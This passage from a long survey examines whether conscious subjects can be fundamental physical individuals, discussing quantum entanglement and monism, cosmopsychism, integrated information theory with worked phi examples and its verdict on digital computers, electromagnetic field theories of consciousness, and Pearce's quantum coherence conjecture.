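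Calosi's main objection is that Schaffer's argument depends on what quantum states are. In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions. One can treat the wavefunction of the universe, the mathematical function that gives its quantum state, as a law that determines how the particles move rather than a description of an object. The many particles are then the fundamental things. Peter Lewis argues in *Holism and Time Symmetry* that quantum mechanics provides no general argument for holism. He finds a specific argument in each of its three main realist interpretations, including Bohm's, but challenges these too. Calosi can accept that Bohm's particles are related holistically. How one particle moves can depend on where all the others are, much as charges affect one another on Köhler's conductor, without the universe being more fundamental than its particles.

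Others deny that the universe has a quantum state. On Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation, a system has a state only relative to another system, and there is no system outside the universe. *Manifesting the Quantum World* (2014) rejects a universal state because a quantum state assigns probabilities to measurement results, and so presupposes the events whose probabilities it gives. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) finds support for monism outside standard quantum mechanics, in a superdeterministic model where experimenters' choices of what to measure are not independent of the particles' hidden properties.

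Many-worlds theorists hold that the universal state never collapses, and some explicitly accept that it is the one fundamental thing. But they usually regard tables and people as patterns in that state, and Calosi argues that such patterns are not its parts. The problem is clearer in a related view, wavefunction realism, which treats the wavefunction as a physical field in a space with three dimensions for every particle in the universe. A table is in ordinary space, which shares no dimensions with that space, so it is hard to see how the table could be part of the field.

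Calosi (2025), in *The One Magic Wave*, adds that the main arguments for the two views conflict. Alyssa Ney favours wavefunction realism because the parts of the field, in its own enormous space, determine the state of the whole. Schaffer's argument relies on cases where the parts do not determine the whole. Calosi discusses ways to reconcile the two views but finds that each reconciliation has a significant drawback.

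In later work, Schaffer makes a more cautious case. Ismael and Schaffer's *Quantum holism* (2016) starts from how we explain coincidences. If two lamps go out at the same moment, we look for a common cause, such as a blown fuse. But suppose Ismael and Schaffer each have a friend in Chapel Hill who teaches philosophy and has a black belt in tae-kwon-do, and whatever happens to one friend also happens to the other. They would probably conclude that they have the same friend. They call this kind of explanation a common ground. Bell's theorem rules out the simple common cause, in which entangled particles carry instructions from their source, so Ismael and Schaffer infer that the particles are aspects of something more basic. This could be the whole of spacetime, with a single quantum state, or the wavefunction in its larger space.

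Ismael and Schaffer claim only that quantum mechanics creates pressure towards this view, and they call an entanglement relation between particles a "plausible alternative". But they think it is ad hoc, like explaining the lamps by inventing a relation of "columinescence". The comparison is a little unfair, because we have independent evidence of fuses, whereas the evidence for a common ground of entangled particles is the same correlation that the entanglement relation would explain.

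### What becomes of a person

If a subject must be a single fundamental individual, and the universe is the only such individual, then no person is a subject. This is a worse result for the strict view than excluding computers or countries, because the view started from the unity of a person's experience.

Porter seeks the unity of the self in entanglement but acknowledges that it may provide "too much unity". A theory of the self must objectively unite the self's parts and objectively separate the self from other selves. He thinks a quantum theory could do both, but only with somewhat unusual dynamics or an unusual account of what exists. Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019) quotes a passage that raises the same worry about identifying people with entangled wholes, and the more familiar worry that brains do not seem to maintain stable entanglement.

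Ismael and Schaffer accept that if everything has a common ground, no two events in the everyday world are wholly distinct. That would not be enough to explain why one person's seeing a book and hearing a bird belong to one experience. It would also apply to one person's seeing the book and another person's hearing the bird, which do not belong to one experience.

### If the universe is the subject

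Cosmopsychists hold that consciousness belongs first to the universe, and they try to derive people from it. In *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation*, Goff argues that this is more promising than building minds out of conscious particles. A party exists because people are revelling, and it is nothing more than their revelling. If minds were related to particles in this way, "Bill is feeling anxious" would just be a way of talking about the particles in Bill's brain, which Goff finds implausible. By contrast, an experience of red is an aspect of the total experience that includes it, so it adds nothing to that total experience but is still fully real. Goff proposes that people are aspects of a conscious universe in the same sense.

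This makes people real but not fundamental, which requires abandoning the strict view. The comparison also leaves out the difficult part, because an experience of red is not itself a subject. Goff admits that it is hard to make sense of a subject within a subject. He replies that we cannot picture a four-dimensional object either, and that we probably know only part of what a subject is.

A different objection does not depend on what we can picture. Each of James's twelve men thinks of one word and is unaware of the other eleven. A universe that had all their thoughts would be thinking of twelve words, so it is unclear how it could include any man's limited point of view. Goff could answer that being unaware of something is not an ingredient of an experience, just as a photograph of one house does not contain the absence of the next house. If so, the universe might share each man's thought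 but not his ignorance. But Goff would still need to explain why there are twelve limited points of view in addition to the unlimited one.

Nagasawa and Wager, in *Panpsychism and Priority Cosmopsychism*, call the task of deriving individual minds from a cosmic one the derivation problem. They compare the cosmic consciousness to a visual field, which is a unity although we can distinguish its left side from its right. They also adapt Schaffer's explanations of how a single fundamental universe can vary from place to place. It might have one property that covers its whole pattern of variation, or it might be red *here* and blue *there*. These suggestions explain how one consciousness can vary, but not how it can contain separate subjects, since the two sides of a visual field can differ in colour without belonging to two people. Nagasawa and Wager offer only a blueprint, and they do not assume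 that the cosmos is a subject. Without that assumption, the theory avoids placing one subject inside another, but it no longer provides the fundamental subject that the strict view requires.

Miller argues in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* that cosmopsychism does not escape the combination problem, because its own problem is also about subjects that are parts of other subjects. Wager's later thesis, *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, reaches a similar conclusion and describes the two problems as "almost identical". The direction of dependence makes some difference, since cosmopsychists do not have to explain how particles' experiences create a new subject. But if one subject cannot be part of another, the problem remains whether the whole or its parts come first.

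In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Kastrup (2018) suggests that living things are "dissociated alters" of a single cosmic consciousness, as if the universe had a condition like multiple personality. This at least describes the kind of division that cosmopsychism needs. Cosmopsychists would also need to explain why the universe dissociates along the boundaries of organisms, which are not sharp.

In *Beyond Combination*, Shani and Joachim Keppler look for an answer in physics. They identify cosmic consciousness with the vacuum, the field that remains when there are no particles. They use stochastic electrodynamics, a minority approach that tries to derive quantum behaviour from a random background field, rather than standard theory, in which the vacuum is entangled. The undisturbed field is as disordered as possible, with no correlations among its different modes of vibration. Keppler has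 proposed that columns of neurons couple to this field, so individual minds would depend on what brains do to it. This could explain why there are separate minds, but through the action of brains rather than the unity of the field.

### Person-sized pieces of the universal state

Someone who wants to treat people as entangled wholes could instead argue that the universal state contains smaller entangled states. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce holds that decoherence never really destroys an entangled state in the brain. He argues that a looser coherence persists, and that the state belongs to a hierarchy of wavefunctions that ends with the wavefunction of the universe. But a system entangled with its surroundings has no wavefunction of its own, so the lower levels of this hierarchy can only be approximate.

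The approximation may be very good. If the overlap *r* in the earlier example is 0.999, the pair will pass a test for Φ⁺ 99.95% of the time. Physicists can safely treat the pair as a whole, but whether something is a subject is supposed to have a yes-or-no answer. Georgiev's rule, that there is one mind for each pure state that does not factorise, is exact. Under this rule the pair has no mind, and if the universe is fully entangled, only the universe has one. A cut-off at 99% would allow smaller minds, but it would be arbitrary.

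A rule could avoid a fixed cut-off by selecting the groups of particles with the strongest entanglement inside them and the weakest across their borders. As two groups interacted more and more strongly, they would start to count as one at some exact point. Such a law is possible, but the selected groups would not have definite states of their own, and having its own definite state was the reason for regarding an entangled system as an individual.

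Physical collapse might provide real borders. If the third qubit in (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2 collapses to 0 or 1, the other two become 00 or 11. They are then separate from the third qubit, but they are not entangled with each other either. If the third qubit's spin instead becomes definite in the sideways direction, the other two end up in Φ⁺ or Φ⁻, which are both entangled. So collapse can turn part of a larger whole into a separate whole, as long as it acts on the right property. Porter's unusual dynamics could take this form. But the best-known collapse theories make positions nearly definite, and Calosi notes that they leave much entanglement in place. Nobody has shown that collapse would produce one whole for each person.

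Many-worlds theorists reject collapse, but they can describe the pair within one branch of the universal state. In the branch where the third qubit is 0, the pair is in the state 00, which again has no entanglement. The pair could keep some entanglement within a branch if the surroundings had recorded less about it. But the branches are only approximately separate, so their borders are no sharper than those of Pearce's smaller wholes.

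In quantum field theory, even empty space is entangled. The FQxI essay on having several things in mind at once explains that a field's values at different places are correlated, and the correlations weaken quickly with distance but never reach zero. For the simplest field whose particles have no mass, doubling the distance cuts the correlations to a quarter of their strength. If the particles have mass, the correlations eventually fall off exponentially. Two people on different continents are therefore less strongly connected than two people in a room, but empty space never fully disconnects them. In the usual rigorous versions of the theory, no bounded region has a pure state of its own, so Georgiev's rule could not assign a mind to a region the size of a head.

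The essay acknowledges that something would have to divide the universal state into pieces the size of a human mind. One of its suggestions is to look at the topology of the entanglement, which is roughly how the connections are arranged, regardless of their exact strengths. Another is that distant galaxies are absent from our experience because our links with them are irrelevant to us as organisms. The second suggestion is plausible, but what is relevant to an organism depends on how the organism works, and functionalists can use that to draw a boundary without mentioning entanglement.

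### No individuals at all

Monists and most of their opponents agree that there are fundamental individuals and disagree about how many. In 2007 James Ladyman and Don Ross argued that physics has no fundamental individuals. On their view, a form of ontic structural realism, a structure of relations is fundamental, and no basic objects have an identity apart from it.

*Manifesting the Quantum World*, which is critical of structural realism, traces that view to two features of quantum mechanics. One is that the parts of an entangled system do not determine its state. The other is that particles of the same type are indiscernible. Two electrons have exactly the same mass and charge, and exchanging them does not produce a new physical situation. In the state (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2, for instance, the exchange only reverses the sign of the whole state, which has no observable effect. If nothing could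 make it true that the electrons had changed places, perhaps they were never two individuals.

Critics reply that a relation needs things to relate. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam accept this and defend a more moderate view, on which there are objects but entangled states are the ways in which they exist. They conclude that the fundamental state is that of the whole world, which brings back the problem of too much unity. *Manifesting the Quantum World* objects that such a state gives only correlations between possible measurement results.

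Ladyman and Ross hold that brains and people are real even though there are no fundamental individuals. They regard objects at every scale as real patterns, which are more than convenient descriptions because they allow predictions we could not otherwise make. A glider in the Game of Life and a person could both be real in this sense. If so, we could no longer distinguish subjects from well-organised collections by saying that subjects are one in reality and collections are one only by description.

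A defender of the strict view can reply that someone is having an experience, so there is at least one subject, and structural realism must be false. But this assumes that every subject is a fundamental individual. A structural realist can start from the same experience and conclude that some subjects are not fundamental individuals.

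## A grid of logic gates and a pocket of electromagnetic field: boundaries without entanglement

Entanglement spreads so easily that, if it set the boundaries of conscious subjects, the universe might be the only subject. Some theorists therefore look for another basis for the boundary. Integrated information theory (IIT) defines it by how a system's parts affect one another. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy have looked for it in the shape of the brain's electromagnetic field. To be useful, such a boundary would have to exist whether or not anyone draws it, enclose something the size of one person's mind, and affect what happens.

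The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced IIT in 2004. Its proponents start from properties they think every possible experience has, then look for physical properties that match. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) lists the properties of experience: it exists for itself, is specific, is one whole, has a definite extent and has structure. Proponents take physical existence to be the power to affect and be affected, so they hold that a conscious system must affect itself as one system.

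### What a cut destroys

To test whether a set of units is one system, IIT's proponents divide it in every possible way and calculate what each division would destroy. They replace the signals that cross the division, in one direction or both, with random noise. If the system's present state singles out some next state with probability *p*, and the noise lowers that probability to *p*′, the loss is

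φ = *p* log₂(*p* / *p*′).

They do a similar calculation for the previous state and keep the smaller loss. Then they find the division that causes the least loss relative to the most that a division of that kind could cause. The loss across that division is the system's φ, so φ measures how well the system holds together at its weakest point.

Suppose two gates, A and B, each copy the other at every tick of a clock. If A holds 1 and B holds 0, at the next tick A will certainly hold 0 and B will hold 1, so *p* = 1. Now replace the signal from B to A with a coin toss. A takes the right value only half the time, so *p*′ = ½ and the loss is log₂ 2 = 1. If coin tosses replace both signals, *p*′ = ¼ and the loss is 2. Each division causes the largest loss possible for its kind, so they tie. Under the rules, the larger loss breaks the tie, so φ = 2. The calculation for the previous state gives the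 same number, because the present values determine the earlier ones.

Now add an indicator light, C, which copies A but affects nothing:

| Candidate | Reason for its value | φ |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A has no effect on itself | 0 |
| A and B | Each depends on the other | 2 |
| A, B and C | Cutting C's outputs destroys nothing | 0 |

Many overlapping sets of units can have some φ, but under a principle that IIT's proponents call exclusion, only the set with the highest φ is an entity. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three noisy units, in which one unit alone has a φ of 0.06, a pair that includes it has 0.17, and all three together have 0.13. The trio is integrated, but it is not an entity because the pair has a higher φ. The general rule is that "what exists is what exists the most." The same rule determines the units, which might be neurons, molecules or whole brain regions,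 and the length of a time step.

The boundary is objective in the sense that a formula determines it, not an observer. The formula might also pick out something of about the right size. In one example, a network of three weakly connected modules breaks up into three entities. Albantakis and colleagues point out that the cerebellum is highly modular and does not contribute to consciousness, although it has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. They expect the main entity in a human brain to lie mostly in the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense lattices. The brain as a whole would be integrated but would not be an entity.

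Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, add that exclusion divides all of space among entities, with no gaps or overlaps. Most of these entities are tiny and have hardly any experience. On this account, a table is a great many minimal subjects. They regard exclusion as a reasonable assumption but admit that introspection does not make it obvious. Hurley's partial unity, in which two experiences share a third, would violate exclusion.

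Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, interpret IIT as implying that the units inside an entity stop existing for as long as the entity lasts. The entity would then be a fused whole, and small subjects would not have to add up to a large one. But calculating φ starts from the behaviour of each unit, and it is odd if facts about units determine what exists when there are no units. Albantakis and colleagues reply that units are what an observer can find by measuring and manipulating a system from outside, whereas only the entity exists for itself. The calculation alone cannot support this claim about existence.

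### The conscious grid

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presented the third version of IIT. Soon afterwards, Scott Aaronson objected on his blog that very simple devices, which do nothing anyone would call intelligent, can have arbitrarily large amounts of integrated information. One device in the exchange that followed was a flat grid of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. If every gate takes its inputs from its neighbours and starts at 0, the whole grid stays at 0 forever.

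Such a grid is highly integrated because cutting it disrupts many gates. An XOR gate with one random input has a random output. Cutting a 100-by-100 grid down the middle randomizes an input to one gate on each side of the cut in every row, so 200 gates have random outputs. If the same 10,000 gates formed a single line, cutting it in the middle would affect only two. Integration therefore increases without limit as the grid gets larger, but does not increase with the length of the line.

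Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious, even while inactive. He thought intuition was a poor guide to such cases and compared the grid's experience to that of someone staring at a blank wall. Aaronson replied that a theory of consciousness should at least get the clear cases right, and that a grid of idle gates is clearly unconscious.

An inactive grid can score highly because φ depends on what the gates would do in other states, as well as on what they are doing. Albantakis and colleagues show this with a network of five units. They measure the amount of experience with a second quantity, Φ, which adds up the contributions of all the groups of units inside an entity and is unrelated to the entangled state Φ⁺. With one particular unit on, Φ was 10.79. With that unit off but able to turn on again, Φ was somewhat higher. With it permanently stuck off, Φ fell to 3.31, although all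 five units held the same values as when it could still turn on.

Barrett and colleagues defend IIT by denying that a high Φ means a lot of consciousness. They argue that an idle grid would experience only empty space, and that this experience would never change. They suggest that the grid would have one experience when first assembled and no more while it stayed idle. Albantakis and colleagues seem to disagree, since they compare the experience of a system that has stopped changing to the "pure presence" that some meditators describe. On either view, the grid would be one subject, even if it were the size of a city. Describing its experience as dull answers the complaint that it has too much consciousness, but doesn't make it easier to believe that the gates form a single individual.

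### Why ordinary computers do not qualify

If consciousness depends on wiring, two machines can behave identically even though only one is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues compare three circuits that count eight coins and then open a gate. Each has three binary units and goes through an equivalent sequence of states. The units form a single entity in two of the circuits, with a Φ of 21.01 in one and 3.64 in the other. The third circuit has no single entity because one unit sends signals to the other two and receives none back, so a cut that blocks only signals back to that unit changes nothing. In principle, a circuit with only one-way signals can reproduce the behaviour of any feedback circuit that works in discrete steps, so outward behaviour could never show that a machine was conscious.

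Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to a simple computer that, like ordinary ones, runs a program stored in its memory. According to IIT, the computer simulated another system perfectly without having an equivalent experience, whatever that system did. They conclude that a digital computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly by simulating every neuron, without reproducing human experience.

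As Shiller pointed out, simulated neurons do not act on one another directly. The parts of an ordinary computer communicate through narrow shared channels, which are weak points. In one of the six-unit networks that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, everything passes through a single unit, and the largest entity has only two units. A new program changes what a computer does but not its wiring.

The verdict does not cover every possible machine. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel describes IIT as potentially very liberal about machine consciousness, since some current systems would already have a little and designers could build systems with as much as they liked. This is compatible with the verdict because a computer could be a crowd of minimal subjects and a large grid of gates on a chip could be one large subject, even if the computer were highly intelligent and the grid did nothing.

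In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) criticises IIT's verdict on conventional computers with variations on a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace someone's neurons. Under IIT, the experience could continue if each new part were a separate device with the old neuron's connections. If a central computer took over the neurons' work instead, the experience would break up, while the person still insisted that nothing had changed. Porter's view of simulated people has the same consequence.

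### The same measure for qubits

Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, extended part of IIT to quantum systems. They began with the controlled-NOT gate, which can act on bits or on qubits and turns 10 into 11. For qubits in such definite states they found the same result as for bits, a joint effect of the two inputs worth 1 ibit. (An ibit is the unit of φ.)

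When the gate produces the entangled state Φ⁺ instead, the pair has a value of 2 ibits and each qubit alone has 0. The pair is certain to pass a test for Φ⁺, so *p* = 1. If a cut leaves two unrelated random qubits, they pass the test a quarter of the time, so *p*′ = ¼ and the loss is log₂ 4 = 2 ibits.

They also considered systems that simply stay as they are. Bits that keep their values have only separate effects, each on its own later value, so nothing makes them one. Three qubits in the GHZ state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2 constrain themselves only as a trio. In another entangled state,

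(|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3,

each qubit and each pair adds a constraint of its own. According to IIT, the pattern of such constraints determines what an experience is like, so the number of entangled qubits would matter less than how their entanglement is arranged.

On this measure, a row of stored bits is an aggregate and an entangled pair is not, as defenders of entangled subjects would like. But classical gates that act on one another also count as unified, which those defenders reject. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham did not calculate φ for whole quantum systems, so they did not show that an entangled pair is an entity. They are unsure whether a system without a definite state of its own could qualify, and whether a qubit remains the same unit from one step to the next. They also set aside the question of how to divide a quantum system into parts.

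### Two subjects, then one

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), with which both Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are affiliated, objects that exclusion makes experience change too abruptly. QRI's *Binding Problem* describes two identical systems that an engineer gradually connects. Each new wire raises the φ of the combination, while the φ of each half stays the same. At some point a single wire gives the combination the higher value, and one large subject replaces two smaller ones, even if each half has billions of parts. Albantakis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a slight change to a six-unit lattice reduces the entity from all six units to four.

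IIT's proponents can accept the jump and reject QRI's assumption that a small physical change can bring only a small change in experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a series of brains being joined one fibre at a time, and anyone who wants a definite number of subjects needs a jump somewhere in that series. Georgiev's rule also has a jump, since under it the slightest entanglement turns two minds into one.

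The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch found a tension within the theory. An experience is supposed to exist for itself, but exclusion makes its existence depend on its neighbours. The pair of gates A and B would stop being an entity if it became part of a larger system with a higher φ, even if A and B still did what they do now. Barrett and colleagues answer that "existing for itself" means only that an experience does not depend on an observer's point of view. This answer is consistent, but it weakens the resemblance to a fundamental individual, which should not stop existing because of how other things are connected.

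It is also unclear what difference being an entity makes. A and B copy each other whether or not their φ is the highest around. When one more wire merges two subjects, the wire has its usual effect on the gates at its ends, and the change in the number of subjects has no further effect. QRI concludes that IIT's subjects appear without any matching change in how the system behaves. A proponent can reply that the entity takes over the causal powers of its units, so it is the entity that acts. But this only changes what gets the credit, like crediting a glider in the Game of Life with switching its cells on and off. Every gate still follows its own rule, so no experiment on the gates could show whether exclusion is true.

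Percy and Gómez-Emilsson raise a problem about time. The set of neurons with the highest φ can change as brain activity changes, and a separate set elsewhere might overtake it. If the original self stays where it was and a new, larger self appears, a person's own consciousness is not always the largest in their brain. Otherwise, the self jumps to the new place without passing through anything in between. IIT's proponents could avoid the choice by denying that a self lasts from moment to moment (as some people already do for other reasons), by changing their account of what exists, or by denying that phenomenal binding needs an explanation. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson do not think the problem refutes the theory.

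The most serious difficulty is that φ has no definite value for a brain. Barrett and colleagues explain that the formulas require a system's next state to depend only on its present one. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it is divided into units and time steps, and the usual divisions of the brain do not meet it. A record of only which neurons are firing, for instance, leaves out chemical changes that affect what the neurons do next. The formulas also treat all states as equally likely, which makes no sense for a quantity such as voltage that varies continuously without fixed limits. Nobody has calculated φ for any real physical system.

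In a measure inspired by IIT, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is. The response is more varied and spreads further in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, and doctors have used the measure to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call it a stand-in for φ rather than an approximation, because nothing can approximate an undefined number. They also note that other theories predict the same results. So IIT gives an objective boundary in toy networks, but researchers can still only hope for one in brains.

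### A pocket in the field

Barrett and colleagues think IIT needs a new formulation for continuous fields, because the most successful theories in physics describe fields rather than separate gates. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also start from a field. A theory that starts from separate neurons has to explain what joins them, but the electromagnetic field is already continuous and fills all of space. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy therefore have to explain what closes off a part of it, which they call the boundary problem.

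QRI lists five requirements for a solution:

- The boundary is the same for every observer, however they are moving.
- It explains why there is one subject per person, and not one per neuron or per country.
- Whatever it encloses behaves in a surprisingly unified way.
- That behaviour still follows from the laws that govern the parts.
- Nothing has to influence distant things instantly.

QRI judges that IIT meets the requirements about observers and size but fails those about behaviour, and knows of no proposal except its own that meets all five. The list is useful for ruling theories out, but QRI does not claim that meeting it is enough to establish one. Köhler's charged metal meets most of the requirements, since the metal has an edge for every observer and its charge behaves as a whole under ordinary physics. The list also reflects a view of what needs explaining, and a functionalist who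 thinks minds can have fuzzy edges has no reason to require a sharp one.

In 2023, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy proposed that the boundary is topological, so it would survive any amount of stretching and bending. Physicists often draw a field as lines that show the direction of its force. They suggest that in some part of the brain, these lines curl back on themselves, so that none crosses from inside to outside and energy circulates within. This closed pocket would be the subject, and its size, shape and inner structure would correspond to features of the experience. Observers who move relative to one another disagree about lengths and about which events are simultaneous, but they would still agree that the loop is closed, because stretching a loop does not open it. Each moment of experience would last a short time, which would allow influences to cross the pocket at ordinary speeds.

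QRI suspects that the pocket lies mostly in the thalamus, a structure deep inside the brain, and that the surrounding neurons operate unconsciously. Precise enough measurements of the brain's field should therefore reveal the pocket or refute the theory. The theory also predicts that conscious and unconscious processing follow different computational principles.

Does a pocket avoid the jump that QRI objects to in IIT? QRI compares the jump to a mathematical theorem but states the theorem backwards. A continuous function can turn a disconnected set into a connected one. It cannot turn a connected set into a disconnected one, such as the numbers 1 and 2. Stated correctly, the theorem applies to pockets as well. Any field *F*₁ can change gradually into any other field *F*₂ through the mixtures

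*F*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*F*₁ + *tF*₂,

as *t* goes from 0 to 1. If *F*₁ has two pockets and *F*₂ has one, the number must change somewhere along the way, and there an arbitrarily small change in the field changes the number of subjects. Gómez-Emilsson's best reply is that a change of topology can have large effects of its own. In solar flares, for instance, magnetic field lines break and rejoin, releasing enormous amounts of energy. This is a real advantage over exclusion if anything similar happens in a brain.

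### Groups in a network

Gómez-Emilsson contrasts the Game of Life with a network of one-way arrows, which illustrates what such boundaries are supposed to do. The network contains groups, called strongly connected components, in which every node can be reached from every other. Within each group, PageRank, a calculation Google developed to rank web pages, gives every node a weight. In its simplest form, each node repeatedly divides its weight equally among the nodes it points to, until the weights stop changing.

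Suppose that A points to B, and B points to A and C. A and B form a group, while C is on its own because nothing leads back from it. Now add an arrow from C to A. All three nodes belong to one group, and their weights satisfy

*a* = *b*/2 + *c*, *b* = *a*, *c* = *b*/2.

If the weights add up to 1, A and B have 0.4 each and C has 0.2. Before the new arrow was added, A and B each had half of their group's weight. The weights then determine how the arrows change, so the structure of the whole group affects what happens next.

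This gives groups the causal role that IIT's entities lack, but the role comes from Gómez-Emilsson's stipulation that each group settles before anything else happens. The nodes can also find the weights by repeatedly passing them along the arrows, with no node having information about the group. Adding one arrow also changed two units into one, which is the kind of jump that QRI objects to in IIT.

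Strong connection also draws the boundary too widely if arrows stand for ordinary causal influence. Most of the brain, including areas that seem to work unconsciously, affects the rest of the brain and is affected by it. Two people in conversation also affect each other, so they would form one group. IIT also requires strong connection, since φ is 0 without it, but it needs exclusion to find a smaller boundary inside the large connected network. Gómez-Emilsson offers the network only as a sketch and does not claim that brains run PageRank. In a physical version, the arrows would need to stand for a relation that is common within a head and absent between heads.

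### What electromagnetism allows

Gómez-Emilsson has acknowledged that the electromagnetic proposal faces strong critiques and that electromagnetic topology may be the wrong kind, but he still expects some form of topology to explain the boundaries. Basic electromagnetism shows how serious the difficulties are.

One problem is that closed field lines are either too rare or too common. Electric field lines normally start and end on charges. For any closed path, Faraday's law says that

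∮ **E** · d**l** = −(rate of change of the magnetic flux through the path).

An electric field line can form a loop only if a changing magnetic field sustains it, because the field added up around the loop would be above zero. The brain's magnetic fields are so weak and change so slowly that this effect is practically zero. Magnetic field lines, by contrast, have no ends and form loops around any household wire that carries a current, so if magnetic loops were enough for a subject, ordinary household appliances would contain subjects.

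Fields also add together. Just outside the head, the brain's magnetic field is roughly 10⁻¹³ tesla, while the Earth's is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ tesla, hundreds of millions of times stronger. The lines of the combined field run almost straight through the head, and any loops in the brain's contribution disappear from the total. There is only one magnetic field at each point, so an observer who wanted to count only the brain's part would have to separate it out. A hospital scanner adds a field of perhaps 3 tesla, and people inside it remain conscious and describe their experiences normally.

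Observers also don't all agree about the loops. A charge at rest has an electric field and no magnetic field. To someone moving past it, the same charge is a current with magnetic loops around it. Stretching a field preserves its topology, but a change in the observer's motion also mixes the electric and magnetic fields, which can create or remove loops. The proposal therefore has trouble meeting QRI's own first requirement.

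Finally, energy can cross a surface that no field line crosses. Field lines show the direction of a force, whereas the flow of energy depends on the electric and magnetic fields together. A wave from outside passes through the surface and adds to the field within. If a pocket were cut off, no information from the eyes could get in and no decision could get out. The brain might load information into a pocket as the pocket forms and read the result as it dissolves, but someone would still have to show that anything isolates the pocket in between. The solar flares do not help much, because they occur in hot gas whose charged particles tend to follow the magnetic lines. Brain tissue is not such a gas, and its magnetic field is far too weak to guide its ions.

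### Fields with softer edges

Johnjoe McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory does not require closed pockets. *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* (Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues) summarises it in a survey of 21 field theories. When neurons fire at unrelated times, their fields largely cancel out, and the information they carry stays unconscious. When many neurons fire in synchrony, their fields reinforce each other and join the conscious field. Synchrony alone is not enough, because the rhythmic waves of an epileptic seizure are strong but too simple to carry complex thoughts.

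McFadden's boundary includes every neuron whose contribution to the field stands out from the background noise. That might well give one subject per head, because the fields weaken quickly with distance. But a contribution can stand out more or less clearly, so the boundary is a matter of degree. McFadden instead explains unity by claiming that the field has no extension in space or time in its own frame of reference. But physicists do not give light a frame of reference, because distances would shrink to nothing at its speed. The slowly changing fields around neurons also behave very differently from a beam of light.

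Cemi does better on causal influence. McFadden holds that fields of about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre can affect whether neurons fire, and that a field must have such effects to be conscious. Experiments on slices of brain tissue support the idea that fields influence neurons, though Percy and colleagues acknowledge that signals across synapses matter much more. They suggest testing whether, in the 200 milliseconds before someone freely moves a finger, the field in the motor cortex is strong enough to affect neurons there and predicts the movement. A positive result would show that the field has effects, but not that it acts as one thing, since each neuron responds only to the field at its own membrane, whatever the field is like elsewhere.

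Other field theorists use statistics to set the boundary of a conscious subject. Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts count groups of neurons as joined when scalp recordings show synchrony between them that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This rule is sensible in a laboratory, but a longer recording can reveal weaker synchrony, and the number of conscious subjects in a brain cannot depend on how long someone records. Percy and colleagues found that no field theory had passed a direct experimental test.

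They also leave open whether fields are real objects or a convenient way to describe what particles do. If fields are only a description, a pocket of field is an aggregate described in another way. If the electromagnetic field is a real object, it extends through the whole universe, and a pocket is a small part of it. The pocket would then not be fundamental by Schaffer's definition, because it depends on the whole field.

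## The human brain: is any quantum whole there large and lasting enough

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, separate cells that exchange signals mostly by releasing chemicals into gaps 20 to 40 nanometres wide. A brain therefore seems to be an aggregate for the same reason that a register of bits is. But the brain is the one candidate whose experience is not in doubt, so a defender of the strict view who thinks that minds are physical has to find a larger unity somewhere in it.

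Vinding and Pearce (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, agree on a short argument that this must be a quantum state:

1. A person has a unified mind.
2. Everything real is physical, so the mind is identical with some physical state.
3. That physical state must therefore be unified too.
4. Only quantum-coherent states seem to be unified in the right way.

A quantum state is coherent as long as the alternatives in its superposition can still interfere with one another. If a mind is identical with a physical state, then the mind is one thing if and only if the state is. The strict view needs a mind to be both one thing and fundamental, and these are different properties, as van Inwagen's view of living bodies illustrates.

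### Pearce's conjecture

Physics describes what things do. It characterises an electron's charge by how the electron attracts and repels other things. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington argued that this leaves open what an electron is like in itself. Pearce proposes that the fields of physics consist of experience, both inside and outside our heads. He calls this view non-materialist physicalism because it keeps the equations of physics and rejects only the assumption that they describe something unfeeling. The view avoids the question of how unfeeling matter could produce feeling, but 86 billion neurons that each had a tiny experience of their own would still not make up a single mind.

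When someone sees a cat, neurons in different places respond to its edges, colour and movement, and they tend to fire in synchrony. Brain recordings show this synchrony on a scale of milliseconds. Pearce suspects that it is a blurred view of a much faster process, in which the same neurons pass through a series of joint superpositions. He regards each superposition as a single state, not a collection of smaller ones, so each would be a single experience. Most would last less than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and the brain would pass through between 10¹³ and 10²⁰ or more every second. Pearce assumes that quantum states never collapse, so he is not proposing new physics.

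He also describes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Researchers would train a network of living neurons in a dish to recognise several inputs, and use ordinary recordings to find out which neurons fire together for each input. They would then look for interference from superpositions that last less than a femtosecond. The possible results are:

| Result | Verdict on the conjecture |
|---|---|
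| No interference | False, because superpositions break down in neurons |
| Interference that involves unrelated neurons | False, because the superpositions are noise |
| Interference that involves all and only the neurons that fire together | Confirmed, at least for the perception of single objects |

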